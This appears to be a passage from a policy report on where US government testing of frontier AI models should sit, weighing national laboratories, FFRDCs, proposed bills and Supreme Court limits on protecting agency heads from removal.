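The laboratories have released less information about their work on biology. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of how much GPT-4o could help experts and novices with physical laboratory tasks such as growing cells. A study like this needs benches, equipment and safety staff, which Los Alamos has and CAISI does not. In October 2024 President Biden asked the Energy Department and other agencies to plan classified tests of chemical and biological risks, and any results would also be classified.

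The laboratories work with CAISI mostly through the TRAINS taskforce. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an item in an AI newsletter, reported that TRAINS would carry out the testing under the Commerce Department's May 2026 agreements with AI companies. The laboratories supply cleared experts and secure computers.

The laboratories are less ready to evaluate AI than their reputation suggests. In a successful application for modernization money, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) said its limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats," according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The $28.4 million award, which began in December 2025, also has to pay for wildfire tracking and a radiation assessment tool. The fund's page shows $7.8 million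 committed so far. Roles were also unsettled in late fiscal 2025, when an NNSA office that works on nuclear security abroad asked 15 laboratory experts what part, if any, it should play in evaluating AI, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make testing compulsory and put the Energy Department in charge. The energy secretary would have 90 days to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Releasing such a model without complying would be illegal and carry a fine of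 at least $1 million a day.

The program would offer classified tests, including attacks by teams as skilled as real adversaries, and would arrange independent assessments where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on its model. The bill requires developers to take part but does not require their models to pass, so the department could not block a release because of a bad result. The secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, within 360 days and update it every year. The program would also prepare options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization." It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

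Two features of the bill would help insulate the program. First, the secretary could propose a new definition of the covered models, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Under H.R. 9363, officials would write the definition themselves. Second, companies could not lawfully release their largest models without taking part, so they would want the program to work. A secretary who left it understaffed would hear complaints from OpenAI and Google as well as from researchers. A court might weaken that incentive, however, by deciding that a company had complied by offering to participate.

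The bill offers little protection in other respects. It does not name a laboratory, authorize money or establish a director's position, so a secretary could run the program with a few officials at headquarters and never involve Livermore or Los Alamos. It also does not require the department to publish test results.

Supporters can point to the Department of Energy's supercomputers and long experience of national security research. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, however, putting market approval for AI in an energy agency will attract scrutiny from industry and civil liberties groups. The article also cites Daniel Ho of Stanford, who has argued that the government needs reports of what goes wrong after release as well as testing beforehand.

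The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and there is no sign that it has moved since. The idea has at least one other Republican supporter, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose office's draft AI bill contains a program with the same name. Tennessee is home to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and supporters of the laboratory model count on this kind of local interest.

### Testbeds and a dedicated AI laboratory

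Other bills would use the laboratories for voluntary programs. Under S. 3952, NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and private companies would build testbeds, which are controlled environments where companies could try their own systems on realistic tasks and attacks to learn what they can do and where they fail. According to the Office of Sen. Todd Young, the bill would also create testbeds for new manufacturing materials and for combining AI with robotics and quantum computing. Much of the program would therefore help companies and scientists use AI, and might compete with security testing for the same computers. The U.S. House draft of the Great American AI Act also has a testbed program, with provisions on coordination between agencies, reimbursement and a progress report.

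These provisions would insulate this work from political turnover mainly by writing the cooperation into law. TRAINS exists by executive decision, and a commerce secretary could quickly disband it. A statutory testbed program would require NIST and the Energy Department to keep working together, although either could put little effort into it.

The most developed plan for a new center is *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The federation wants the Commerce Department to sponsor an FFRDC that would evaluate models, develop standards, study security risks and advise on export controls. CAISI would oversee the laboratory and exchange staff with it. A large part of the argument is that the laboratory could pay researchers more than the federal pay cap allows, but the federation also expects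 some to accept less than industry pays in return for the freedom to choose important problems and publish the results.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed two possible sizes for a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for AI. A prototype with dozens of staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The full version would be comparable to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, an FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million. The federation's separate proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would instead enlarge the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) inside the Commerce Department. It estimates running costs of $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up secure computing. On these figures, an FFRDC would not clearly be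 cheaper than a larger CAISI, but it would have an advantage in hiring.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its existing federally funded research and development centers, such as MITRE's security engineering center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors of AI models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold (Federal Register, 2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the order gives CAISI no role. Liu objects that the same official would set the standard and judge who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Under Liu's proposal, government agencies would still make the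 final decision. The centers have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

Liu considers the extra time and cost manageable because the contracts are already in place. But Congress limits the number of staff-years that the Defense Department may buy from its FFRDCs each year. Officials told government auditors in 2018 that demand was well above the limit and that they were putting off work because of it. Unless Congress raised the limit, AI assessments would have to displace other work. Every year since 1993, Congress has also barred the department from creating new FFRDCs, so a dedicated AI center would need a different sponsor.

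The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an independent research institution modeled on RAND, which helped develop American nuclear strategy during the Cold War. The institution would do the long-term analysis underlying AI policy, which differs from testing each new model before release.

| Proposal | Who would do the testing | Must companies take part? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
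| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | An Energy Department program, with no laboratory named | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Seven years |
| S. 3952 testbeds | NIST and the Energy Department, using national laboratories | No | Seven years |
| Commerce Department AI laboratory | A new FFRDC that CAISI oversees | No | Renewable agreements of up to five years |
| Liu's assessors | Existing Defense Department FFRDCs | No | Existing contracts |

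### The CVE contract

The most instructive test of the FFRDC model so far is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives each publicly reported software flaw its own number so that different organizations can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE has run the program since 1999, and CISA pays for it through an FFRDC that MITRE operates for the Department of Homeland Security.

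On April 15, 2025, a letter from MITRE to the program's board leaked. It warned that the contract would run out the next day, and that an interruption could harm vulnerability databases, security products and emergency response. The news alarmed security specialists around the world, and within hours CISA exercised an option that extended the contract by 11 months.

CISA later said that the cause was contract administration, not a lack of money. If that is right, a program that much of the world relied on came within a day of lapsing without anyone trying to end it, which is hardly reassuring for a small AI testing center. MITRE's long relationship with its sponsor did not prevent this, because the sponsoring agreement keeps the center open while separate contracts and orders pay for each project. An AI evaluation team at Livermore would depend on the same kind of project funding.

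The program also had many users who noticed at once. Members of its board announced a nonprofit foundation that could take it over, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency launched its own vulnerability database a few weeks later. CAISI's evaluations have far fewer daily users, so a lapse might go unnoticed outside the AI policy world until the staff had left.

*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June 2026 on a plan to write CISA's part in the vulnerability program into law through the annual defense bill. The plan followed what the article called the previous year's "contracting fiasco." The program had run for more than 25 years under one contractor, but its supporters still thought it needed a statute. A legal duty on CISA would make the program harder to drop, but it would not supply money or replace the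 staff CISA has lost.

### Layoffs, new names and rebid contracts

Scientists at the weapons laboratories work for contractors, so they were protected from the mass firings of February 2025. According to the Associated Press, the administration dismissed up to 350 of the federal employees at the National Nuclear Security Administration, who supervise the laboratories. It reversed nearly all of the dismissals within days.

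Contractor employees at national laboratories and federally funded research centers can still lose their jobs when money runs short, and they have no right of appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado laid off 114 people in May 2025. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, cut about 550 jobs that October after two rounds of layoffs in 2024. MITRE laid off more than 400 people in Virginia in 2025 after the administration canceled some of its contracts. A contractor can cut staff faster than an agency because it does not have to follow the civil service's layoff procedures.

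A sponsor can also change a laboratory's purpose. Gallo's list of current FFRDCs includes the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which was the National Renewable Energy Laboratory until late 2025. Its operator, formerly the Alliance for Sustainable Energy, is now the Alliance for Energy Innovation. The change closely resembles the conversion of the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, and private operation did not prevent it. In December 2025 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, went further and announced that the National Science Foundation would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, whose climate work he criticized. The center was still on the official FFRDC list in February 2026, but being run by a university consortium since 1960 had not protected it from the planned breakup.

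Contract renewals give a sponsor another lawful way to change a laboratory's management. From fiscal 1998 to 2009, Congress told the Energy Department to open its laboratory contracts to competition unless the secretary granted a waiver. The department now decides case by case, and it lists a decision to change a laboratory's focus or mission as one reason to hold a competition. An administration that disliked a testing program could therefore rebid the contract without faulting the contractor's performance.

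Rebidding a laboratory's contract would be slow and expensive. In 2009 the Department of Energy estimated that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. It also concluded that new contractors had mostly not outperformed the old ones. Los Alamos got a new contractor in 2018 after health and safety failures, but the University of California was a partner in both the old and the new management. Competition threatens a laboratory's senior managers more than its scientists, who usually keep their jobs under the new operator. The threat of losing the contract might still make those managers cautious about upsetting the sponsor.

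### Who controls the work

The sponsor's control over daily work is a greater weakness than any of these. At the Defense Department, each FFRDC's main sponsor must approve all of the center's work before it goes on contract. The Energy Department keeps a field office at each laboratory, and in a 2013 report, three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, complained that officials preapproved and double-checked decisions that research teams should make. An official could stop an AI evaluation without breaking the sponsoring agreement by declining to approve the next project, and the laboratory would move its staff to other work.

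The Energy Department's current AI program shows how quickly laboratories follow a new agenda. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research, in November 2025. By July 2026, Los Alamos and Sandia were leading 13 of its projects, on subjects such as fusion energy and nuclear fuel (Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). By October, the department had 297 projects and was using the president's new term for the technology, "Super Intelligence" (Department of Energy (2026), in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Whatever their scientific merit, the projects draw on the same AI specialists and computers that model testing would need, and a president with other priorities could redirect them just as quickly.

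The Energy Department lets its laboratories spend around 6 percent of their budgets on research that their own scientists propose. Livermore did about $2.2 billion of federally funded research in fiscal 2024, so its share could come to roughly $130 million, or 13 times CAISI's annual appropriation. A laboratory director could use a little of this money to keep an evaluation team together through a year or two of political hostility. The department reviews these programs annually, though, so the team would need to avoid becoming controversial.

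The executive branch can also change the rules that make FFRDCs stable. Regulations set the requirements for reviews, renewals and orderly closure, and in 2025 the administration redrafted that part of the purchasing rules. The new version, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), keeps separate provisions on establishing, reviewing and terminating FFRDCs, but a later administration could weaken them without congressional approval.

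### Secrecy, distance and ties to AI companies

Laboratories that work on weapons are used to keeping results secret. Anthropic has said in its safety reports that it does not publish the results of the NNSA's nuclear evaluations, which is reasonable for that subject, but the habit could spread to subjects where secrecy is less justified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework, completed in August 2026, was still unpublished the following month. Supporters of the laboratories can reply that many laboratories mainly do open science. Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley publish constantly, and an unclassified testing program could go to one of them while nuclear evaluations stayed at Los Alamos or Livermore. Even there, the sponsor could discourage publication, so a laboratory would not have been immune to an order like the one CAISI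 received in June.

The weapons mission could also shape what testers look for. The NNSA wants to use AI to speed up the development of nuclear weapons, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting. The agency would be buying AI to help its own weapons designers while checking that the same models did not help other people design nuclear weapons. Its experts are the right people to judge nuclear risk, but they have no special reason to notice when a model deceives its users or helps someone commit fraud.

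Distance from Washington is another drawback. A finding from Los Alamos would normally pass through a field office, the NNSA and the energy secretary before it reached the White House, and any of them could delay or soften it. Industry also prefers the present arrangement. When CAISI signed its May 2026 agreements, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance called it "the right institutional home within government" for AI evaluation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). But CAISI is part of a cabinet department, yet it had little say in the decisions about Anthropic's Mythos model. A laboratory could hardly have had less influence, and the White House would have found it harder to borrow its staff.

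Conflicts of interest may be the most serious problem. FFRDCs must be free of them, yet the laboratories are becoming some of the AI companies' most prominent partners. Since August 2025, Los Alamos has run OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million to build AI models with industry. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations to support the Genesis Mission, including all five companies known to have testing agreements with CAISI. A laboratory that relies on a company's model for its research has a reason not to publish an embarrassing report about it, and its managers may worry about losing early access to the next version.

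The laboratories' defenders can answer that the laboratories are customers of these companies and do not depend on them for funding. A customer who plans to use a model near nuclear secrets has good reason to find its faults. This argument is reasonable for security flaws, which would hurt the laboratory itself, but weaker for harms to other people. A laboratory could reduce the conflict of interest by separating its evaluators from the scientists who use the models and by publishing a list of its company partnerships. CAISI has a milder conflict of interest because it depends on companies to give it access voluntarily.

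The partnerships also carry a security risk. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that sharing data among laboratories, companies and universities gives hackers more ways in. An intrusion meant to steal a company's model could be mistaken for an attack on nuclear systems. Evaluation would increase this risk if laboratories stored the unreleased weights of several companies' models, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow.

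### How long a new center would take

Creating an FFRDC is slow because the sponsor must show that no existing organization can meet the need, announce its plans publicly and choose an operator. NIST's cybersecurity center took 17 months from the first notice in April 2013 to the contract award in September 2014. If the Commerce Department published a notice for an AI laboratory in January 2027, it would have an operator in June 2028 on the same schedule. A five-year agreement would then run to June 2033, past the end of the next presidential term. But the laboratory would be only seven months old when a new president took office in January 2029, with few results and few people who depended on it.

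Using an existing laboratory would save most of the time needed to set up a new one. CAISI can already pay a laboratory for specific work, and the ten laboratories in TRAINS have staff with security clearances. Los Alamos spends more than CAISI's annual budget every day, so a testing program would hardly strain it. But such a small program would matter little to the laboratory's managers, who would have no strong reason to fight for it if the sponsor lost interest.

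Joint sponsorship would make it harder for one secretary to close an AI laboratory. The rules let several agencies share an FFRDC as long as one takes the lead. If the Commerce, Energy and Defense Departments sponsored the laboratory together, a secretary who wanted to withdraw would have to offer the others the chance to carry on. A president could still close it by directing all three, but one secretary could not close it alone. Congress could also require the sponsors to have frontier models tested and set a dollar amount for the work in the annual spending law. In April 2025, CVE had an experienced contractor and a loyal international following, but no law required CISA to keep paying for it.

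## Fixed terms and independent leadership

Protected funding or a home in a national laboratory would not stop a president or cabinet secretary from replacing the person who runs the testing. Reformers therefore often propose giving that person a fixed term, as the FBI director has, or putting a bipartisan board in charge. Both arrangements are much weaker if officials can be dismissed without a good reason, and Congress can no longer count on being able to forbid that. The Supreme Court struck down this protection for the single heads of two agencies in 2020 and 2021, and for the members of a major commission in June 2026. Its reasoning probably covers most other agencies.

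### Terms, for-cause protection and boards

A fixed term sets how long an official normally serves, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* (2026), a term by itself "might inhibit, but not prevent" an early dismissal. A term can also increase political control. In 1789 James Madison proposed that the comptroller of the Treasury serve for a set number of years while remaining removable by the president. The comptroller would then depend on the president, who could fire him, and on the Senate, which would have to approve each reappointment.

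For-cause protection usually allows removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," so a disagreement over policy is not enough.

A board divides an agency's leadership among several people. Congress usually staggers their terms so that seats open on different dates, which slows a new president's appointments. It also often limits how many members may come from one party, which narrows the choice of appointees, but neither rule restricts the president's power to dismiss members.

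The five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer law, served staggered seven-year terms. No more than three could belong to the same party, and the president could remove members only for cause.

### How quickly a president can change a board

If a board has n members who each serve T years, and the terms end at even intervals, a seat opens every T/n years. When n is odd, a majority is (n + 1)/2 seats. A president who starts with no allies on the board therefore waits at most

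(n + 1)/2 × T/n years

for a majority, provided that members serve their full terms and the president fills each vacancy at once.

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven members with 14-year terms, so a seat opens every two years. A president fills two seats in four years and needs up to eight years to fill the four that make a majority.

| Structure | A seat opens every | Seats filled in four years | Longest wait for control |
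|---|---|---|---|
| Seven members, 14-year terms (Federal Reserve) | 2 years | 2 | 8 years |
| Five members, seven-year terms (FTC) | 1.4 years | 2 or 3 | 4.2 years |
| Five members, five-year terms | 1 year | 4 | 3 years |
| One director, ten-year term (FBI) | 10 years | 0 or 1 | 10 years |
| One director, five-year term | 5 years | 0 or 1 | 5 years |

In practice, boards change faster than this because members leave early. If Federal Reserve governors served seven years on average instead of 14, a seat would open every year and a president could appoint a majority in a single term. Presidents also usually inherit some members whom their own party appointed.

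Five-year terms for a single director would begin at different points in the four-year presidential term. If a testing center's director started a five-year term on January 1, 2027, later terms would start in 2032 and 2037. The president leaving office in January 2037 could then install a director less than three weeks before a successor arrived. The Census Bureau director's terms follow this calendar. A four-year term that always began midway through a presidential term would avoid this problem and give the president one appointment per term.

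These waits assume that members can stay until their terms end. If the president can dismiss them at will, gaining control can take a day. In March 2025, the FTC had two Republicans and two Democrats after its former chair resigned, and Donald Trump fired both Democrats. The limit of three members per party did not keep the commission bipartisan, because it does not require the president to fill the other seats. The commission still had only two members when the Supreme Court ruled on the dismissals fifteen months later.

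### Why the Court overruled Humphrey's Executor

Trump told the two commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, a reason the law did not allow for removing them. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts because of a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired a conservative FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, over policy. The Court held that Congress could protect the commission's members because the commission exercised no executive power, only "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" power. Congress relied on that decision for 90 years as it created dozens of independent agencies.

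The Supreme Court overruled the precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to a single president, who cannot carry out the laws alone, so Congress creates officers to help. Those officers use the president's power, he wrote, and the president can answer for how they use it only by being able to remove them. Roberts cited the First Congress, which deleted a clause giving the president power to remove the secretary of foreign affairs because the clause implied that the power came from Congress. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which upheld President Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster in Portland, Oregon.

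On this view the FTC was an easy case because it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues on behalf of the United States, all of which Roberts classed as executive power. He rejected the argument that Congress had relied on the old rule, writing that insulating officials from the president often just gives Congress more influence over them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution does not mention removal and leaves such choices to Congress and the president. She argued that accountability is one value among several, alongside continuity and impartial administration. She pointed out that presidents already influenced the FTC by choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and could always remove a commissioner who neglected the job. Her most practical argument was that, without removal protection,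 a president can get around a party-balance rule by firing the other party's members and can cut a long term short at any time.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but noted that some agencies had stayed independent without any written protection. The laws that created the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission do not limit the president's power to remove commissioners, yet by custom presidents had generally left them alone. After the ruling, a president has less reason to respect that custom.

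### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs to 2038. A housing official had accused her of claiming two homes as her principal residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the board. Trump demanded her resignation and sent a dismissal letter five days later. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history.

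In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as the FTC ruling, the Supreme Court let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Roberts, writing for a majority of five, held that courts can review the president's reasons and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. He also held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A social media post did not meet that standard. The Court did not decide whether Trump could remove her after following the right procedure.

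The majority justified the Federal Reserve's special treatment by its history. Congress created the First and Second Banks of the United States in 1791 and 1816 and let private shareholders choose most of their directors, because the founders feared political control of money. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined him in the FTC case, thought the two rulings were in serious tension and that the Court should not have decided the constitutional question at that stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the central bank as the only exception so far for high-level executive officers and suggests that courts may look for similar founding-era examples when other agencies claim an exception.

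An AI testing center would struggle to find an early precedent for its independence. The closest may be the Mint Board of 1792, which supervised a form of technical measurement, tests of the purity of the nation's coins. Sotomayor cited it as an early body with some independence, but Roberts pointed out that most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could fire at any time.

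### Whether testing is executive power

The FTC ruling left open what happens to bodies that do not regulate anyone. Roberts wrote that an office created by Congress does not necessarily have executive power. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which an earlier case had treated as assisting Congress. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects further litigation over which agencies perform a core executive function.

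Supporters of a protected testing center could base a reasonable argument on that passage. CAISI's testing is voluntary, and H.R. 9363 would give its director no power to regulate, so the center would have none of the three powers that decided the FTC case.

The opposing case is stronger while the center stays in the Commerce Department. The postmaster in the 1926 case did not regulate anyone either, and the Court still held that the president could fire him. Roberts also tied the exception to bodies that work for Congress, writing that lawmakers may set up independent agencies to assist with their own functions but may not "foist those agencies upon the President." CAISI works for the executive branch. It signs agreements with companies on the government's behalf, leads a taskforce of federal agencies, assesses foreign adversaries' models and represents the United States abroad. Courts give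 presidents particular latitude in foreign affairs. The passage that leaves room for exceptions had only five votes, because Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not that part.

Giving the center more power over companies would further weaken its claim to independence. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The Great American AI Act draft would let the center's director license auditors and refer cases to the attorney general, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would force developers to submit their largest models for testing. Either bill would probably let the president remove the person in charge at will. Congress could make testing compulsory or try to protect the official who runs it from removal, but it is unlikely to be able to do both within the executive branch.

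### Directors appointed by a department head

Courts are more likely to uphold protection from removal for lower-ranking officials. The Constitution lets Congress give a department head the power to appoint "inferior officers," who work under a more senior official. The Supreme Court has twice upheld limits on removing such officers, in 1886 for a naval officer whom the secretary of the navy had tried to discharge, and in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) for an independent counsel investigating a senior official. CAISI's director fits the general description of an inferior officer, because the commerce secretary fills the post and the director of NIST supervises it.

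A for-cause rule for the CAISI director would also avoid the two layers of removal protection that the Supreme Court struck down in 2010. In that case, members of an accounting oversight board could be removed only for cause, by commissioners who were themselves presumed to have the same protection. The president can fire the commerce secretary and NIST's director at will, so protecting the CAISI director would create only one layer.

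Nobody knows whether those older decisions will survive. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not explicitly address inferior officers, and that its broad language raises the question of whether a president could fire them directly. Sotomayor saw little in the majority's logic that would exempt them, since the majority insisted that the chain of control run down to the "lowest officers." The government's lawyer acknowledged at oral argument that the government's reasoning extended to them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Gillian Metzger, an administrative law expert at Columbia University, was struck by the breadth of the ruling, which could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

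More than four months after the FTC ruling, however, a federal appeals court upheld protection from removal for the director of Voice of America, who also worked under a more senior agency head. The decision suggests that some limits on removing second-tier officials still apply, at least until the Supreme Court takes up the question.

The Court had described its exception as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. CAISI's director manages a staff and so already fits that description poorly. The seat in White House policy meetings that H.R. 9363 offers would give the center more influence, but its director would look more like a policymaker and so be harder to protect from removal.

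Congress could still add a for-cause clause at little legal risk. When the Court finds a removal clause invalid, it has usually struck only that clause and kept the rest of the law, so the center would probably survive. The political risk could be greater, since the White House would likely oppose the clause and the bill could lose some Republican votes. Supporters should not give up a publication duty in exchange for the clause.

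### How officials with fixed terms have fared

The FBI is the usual model for a fixed term. In 1976 Congress limited directors to a single ten-year term, partly to prevent another tenure like that of J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the bureau and its predecessor for 48 years. The limit also let a director outlast a two-term president, according to Fordham Law News. But Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024) explains that Congress knowingly left the president free to fire the director. Members conceded on the record that allowing removal only for cause would probably be unconstitutional, even under the more permissive law of the time. Chu and Hogue (2011), in *FBI Directorship*, confirm that the statute places no conditions on removal.

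President Bill Clinton fired FBI Director William Sessions in 1993 after a critical ethics report. President Donald Trump fired James Comey in 2017, while the FBI was investigating links between Trump's campaign and Russia. Of the six directors who took office under the ten-year term between 1978 and 2017, only Robert Mueller completed it.

The dismissal most relevant to a testing body came on August 1, 2025, when Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier, the bureau had reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump claimed without evidence that someone had rigged the figures. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer 86 to 8 for a four-year term, which had more than two years left. The law set her term but did not protect her from dismissal or require the president to explain the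 decision to Congress.

| Official | Term | Time served | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Sessions, FBI | 10 years | Under 6 years | Clinton fired him |
| James Comey, FBI | 10 years | Under 4 years | Trump fired him |
| Christopher Wray, FBI | 10 years | Over 7 years | He resigned after Trump announced a replacement |
| Erika McEntarfer, labor statistics | 4 years | 18 months | Trump fired her |
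| Andrew Saul, Social Security | 6 years | 2 years | President Joe Biden fired him |
| David Huitema, government ethics | 5 years | 2 months | Trump fired him |
| Sethuraman Panchanathan, National Science Foundation | 6 years | Under 5 years | He resigned amid planned cuts |

After Comey's dismissal, Government Executive (2017) compiled a list of fixed-term offices that includes most of these posts. Democrats have used the same power, as in Saul's case. The law allowed his removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Justice Department concluded in 2021 that earlier Supreme Court rulings had made the limit unenforceable, and Biden fired him the next day.

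The table overstates the weakness of terms because it lists only those that ended early. William Beach, whom Trump appointed to lead the Bureau of Labor Statistics, finished his four-year term under Biden. France Córdova led the National Science Foundation for six years under Barack Obama and Trump. Wray, another Trump appointee, served throughout Biden's presidency. A term makes it normal for an official to stay, and a president who wants to avoid a quarrel will usually accept this. Terms failed to protect officials when a president wanted them gone and was willing to take the criticism.

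Public attention would give a testing center's director little protection from dismissal. Dismissing the head of the FBI dominates the news for weeks, whereas CAISI has lost two directors in 2026 with little notice outside Washington and the technology press. A five-year term might have made the Commerce Department hesitate, but it would not have given either director a right to stay in the job.

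### What Congress can still require

Congress can set qualifications for the post. H.R. 9363 requires only enough experience to advise and lead. The Census Bureau's law requires that the director be chosen without regard to party and have experience in managing large organizations and in collecting and analyzing statistics. A similar rule for CAISI could require a record of technical research or security testing. It should not exclude people who have worked for AI companies, because much of the relevant expertise is there. Qualifications are only a minimum, however. Trump's first nominee to replace McEntarfer, E.J. Antoni, had a doctorate in economics and would have met most reasonable requirements. The White House withdrew his nomination after less than two months because of doubts in the Senate about his judgment and independence.

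That episode supports requiring Senate confirmation, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the remaining options. A president who fired a director would then need a replacement the Senate would accept. But confirmation would weaken the legal case for for-cause protection. The precedents for protecting lower officials are strongest when a department head appoints them, and a director nominated by the president would look more like an FTC commissioner. Confirmation would also leave the post empty for longer, and CAISI already has trouble keeping a permanent head.

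Congress could instead reserve the post for a career official. Federal law already provides for reserved posts in the Senior Executive Service, the government's corps of top managers, where public confidence in impartiality requires it. An agency normally needs a reason, such as misconduct or poor performance, to remove a career executive who has finished a trial year. A new agency head also cannot reassign one against their will for the first 120 days. This would keep a director in place through the early months of a new administration, when incoming officials know least about the center. Career status would still protect the director's employment better than their control of the center, because the secretary could later move them to another job on short notice and dismiss them for refusing.

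A notice requirement would make a dismissal slower and more public. The president must send Congress written reasons at least 60 days before removing the Census Bureau's director. For inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, the law requires 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. Ronald Reagan fired every inspector general when he took office in 1981, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving the required notice. That September, a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because the president could give notice and fire them again 30 days later.

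A notice rule would work better if it had an automatic consequence. Congress could provide that the director keeps full authority until the notice period ends, and that any evaluation completed by the date of the notice becomes public at the end of that period. A president could still remove the director, but doing so would not keep a completed evaluation from the public. After the FTC ruling, it is unclear whether courts would enforce even a short delay, but a notice rule has a better chance than a for-cause rule because it lets the president remove the director for any reason. The law would also need to cover resignations, since an official who resigns under pressure triggers no notice.

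Limits on acting heads address a different tactic, in which an administration leaves the post empty and gives the work to someone it already trusts. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally limits acting service to 210 days, but only for posts that need Senate confirmation, so it does not cover CAISI's director. If it did, the time allowed after the July 2026 vacancy would run out in mid-February 2027. Congress could write a similar limit into the center's statute and name the most senior career scientist as the automatic stand-in. Having a career stand-in helped at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, where McEntarfer's deputy took over after her dismissal and the next monthly jobs report came out on schedule.

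The statute would have to make its succession rule exclusive. When the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau resigned in 2017, the bureau's law made the deputy director the acting head, but Trump appointed his budget director under the general vacancies law. A judge refused to block the appointment.

A board would cost more than most of these measures. Five full-time members at close to $200,000 each would take about a tenth of CAISI's $10 million budget. Without protection from dismissal, the board might provide less stability than a single career director.

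The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorum rules, which require a minimum number of members for a decision, and supermajority votes, which would give minority-party members a say. Both can paralyze an agency. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had fired a member, leaving it one short of a quorum. For a testing center, the law could require results to be published by default and let a part-time board withhold one only by a supermajority vote. If a president then emptied the board, no one would be able to withhold a report.

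### Accountability and measurement

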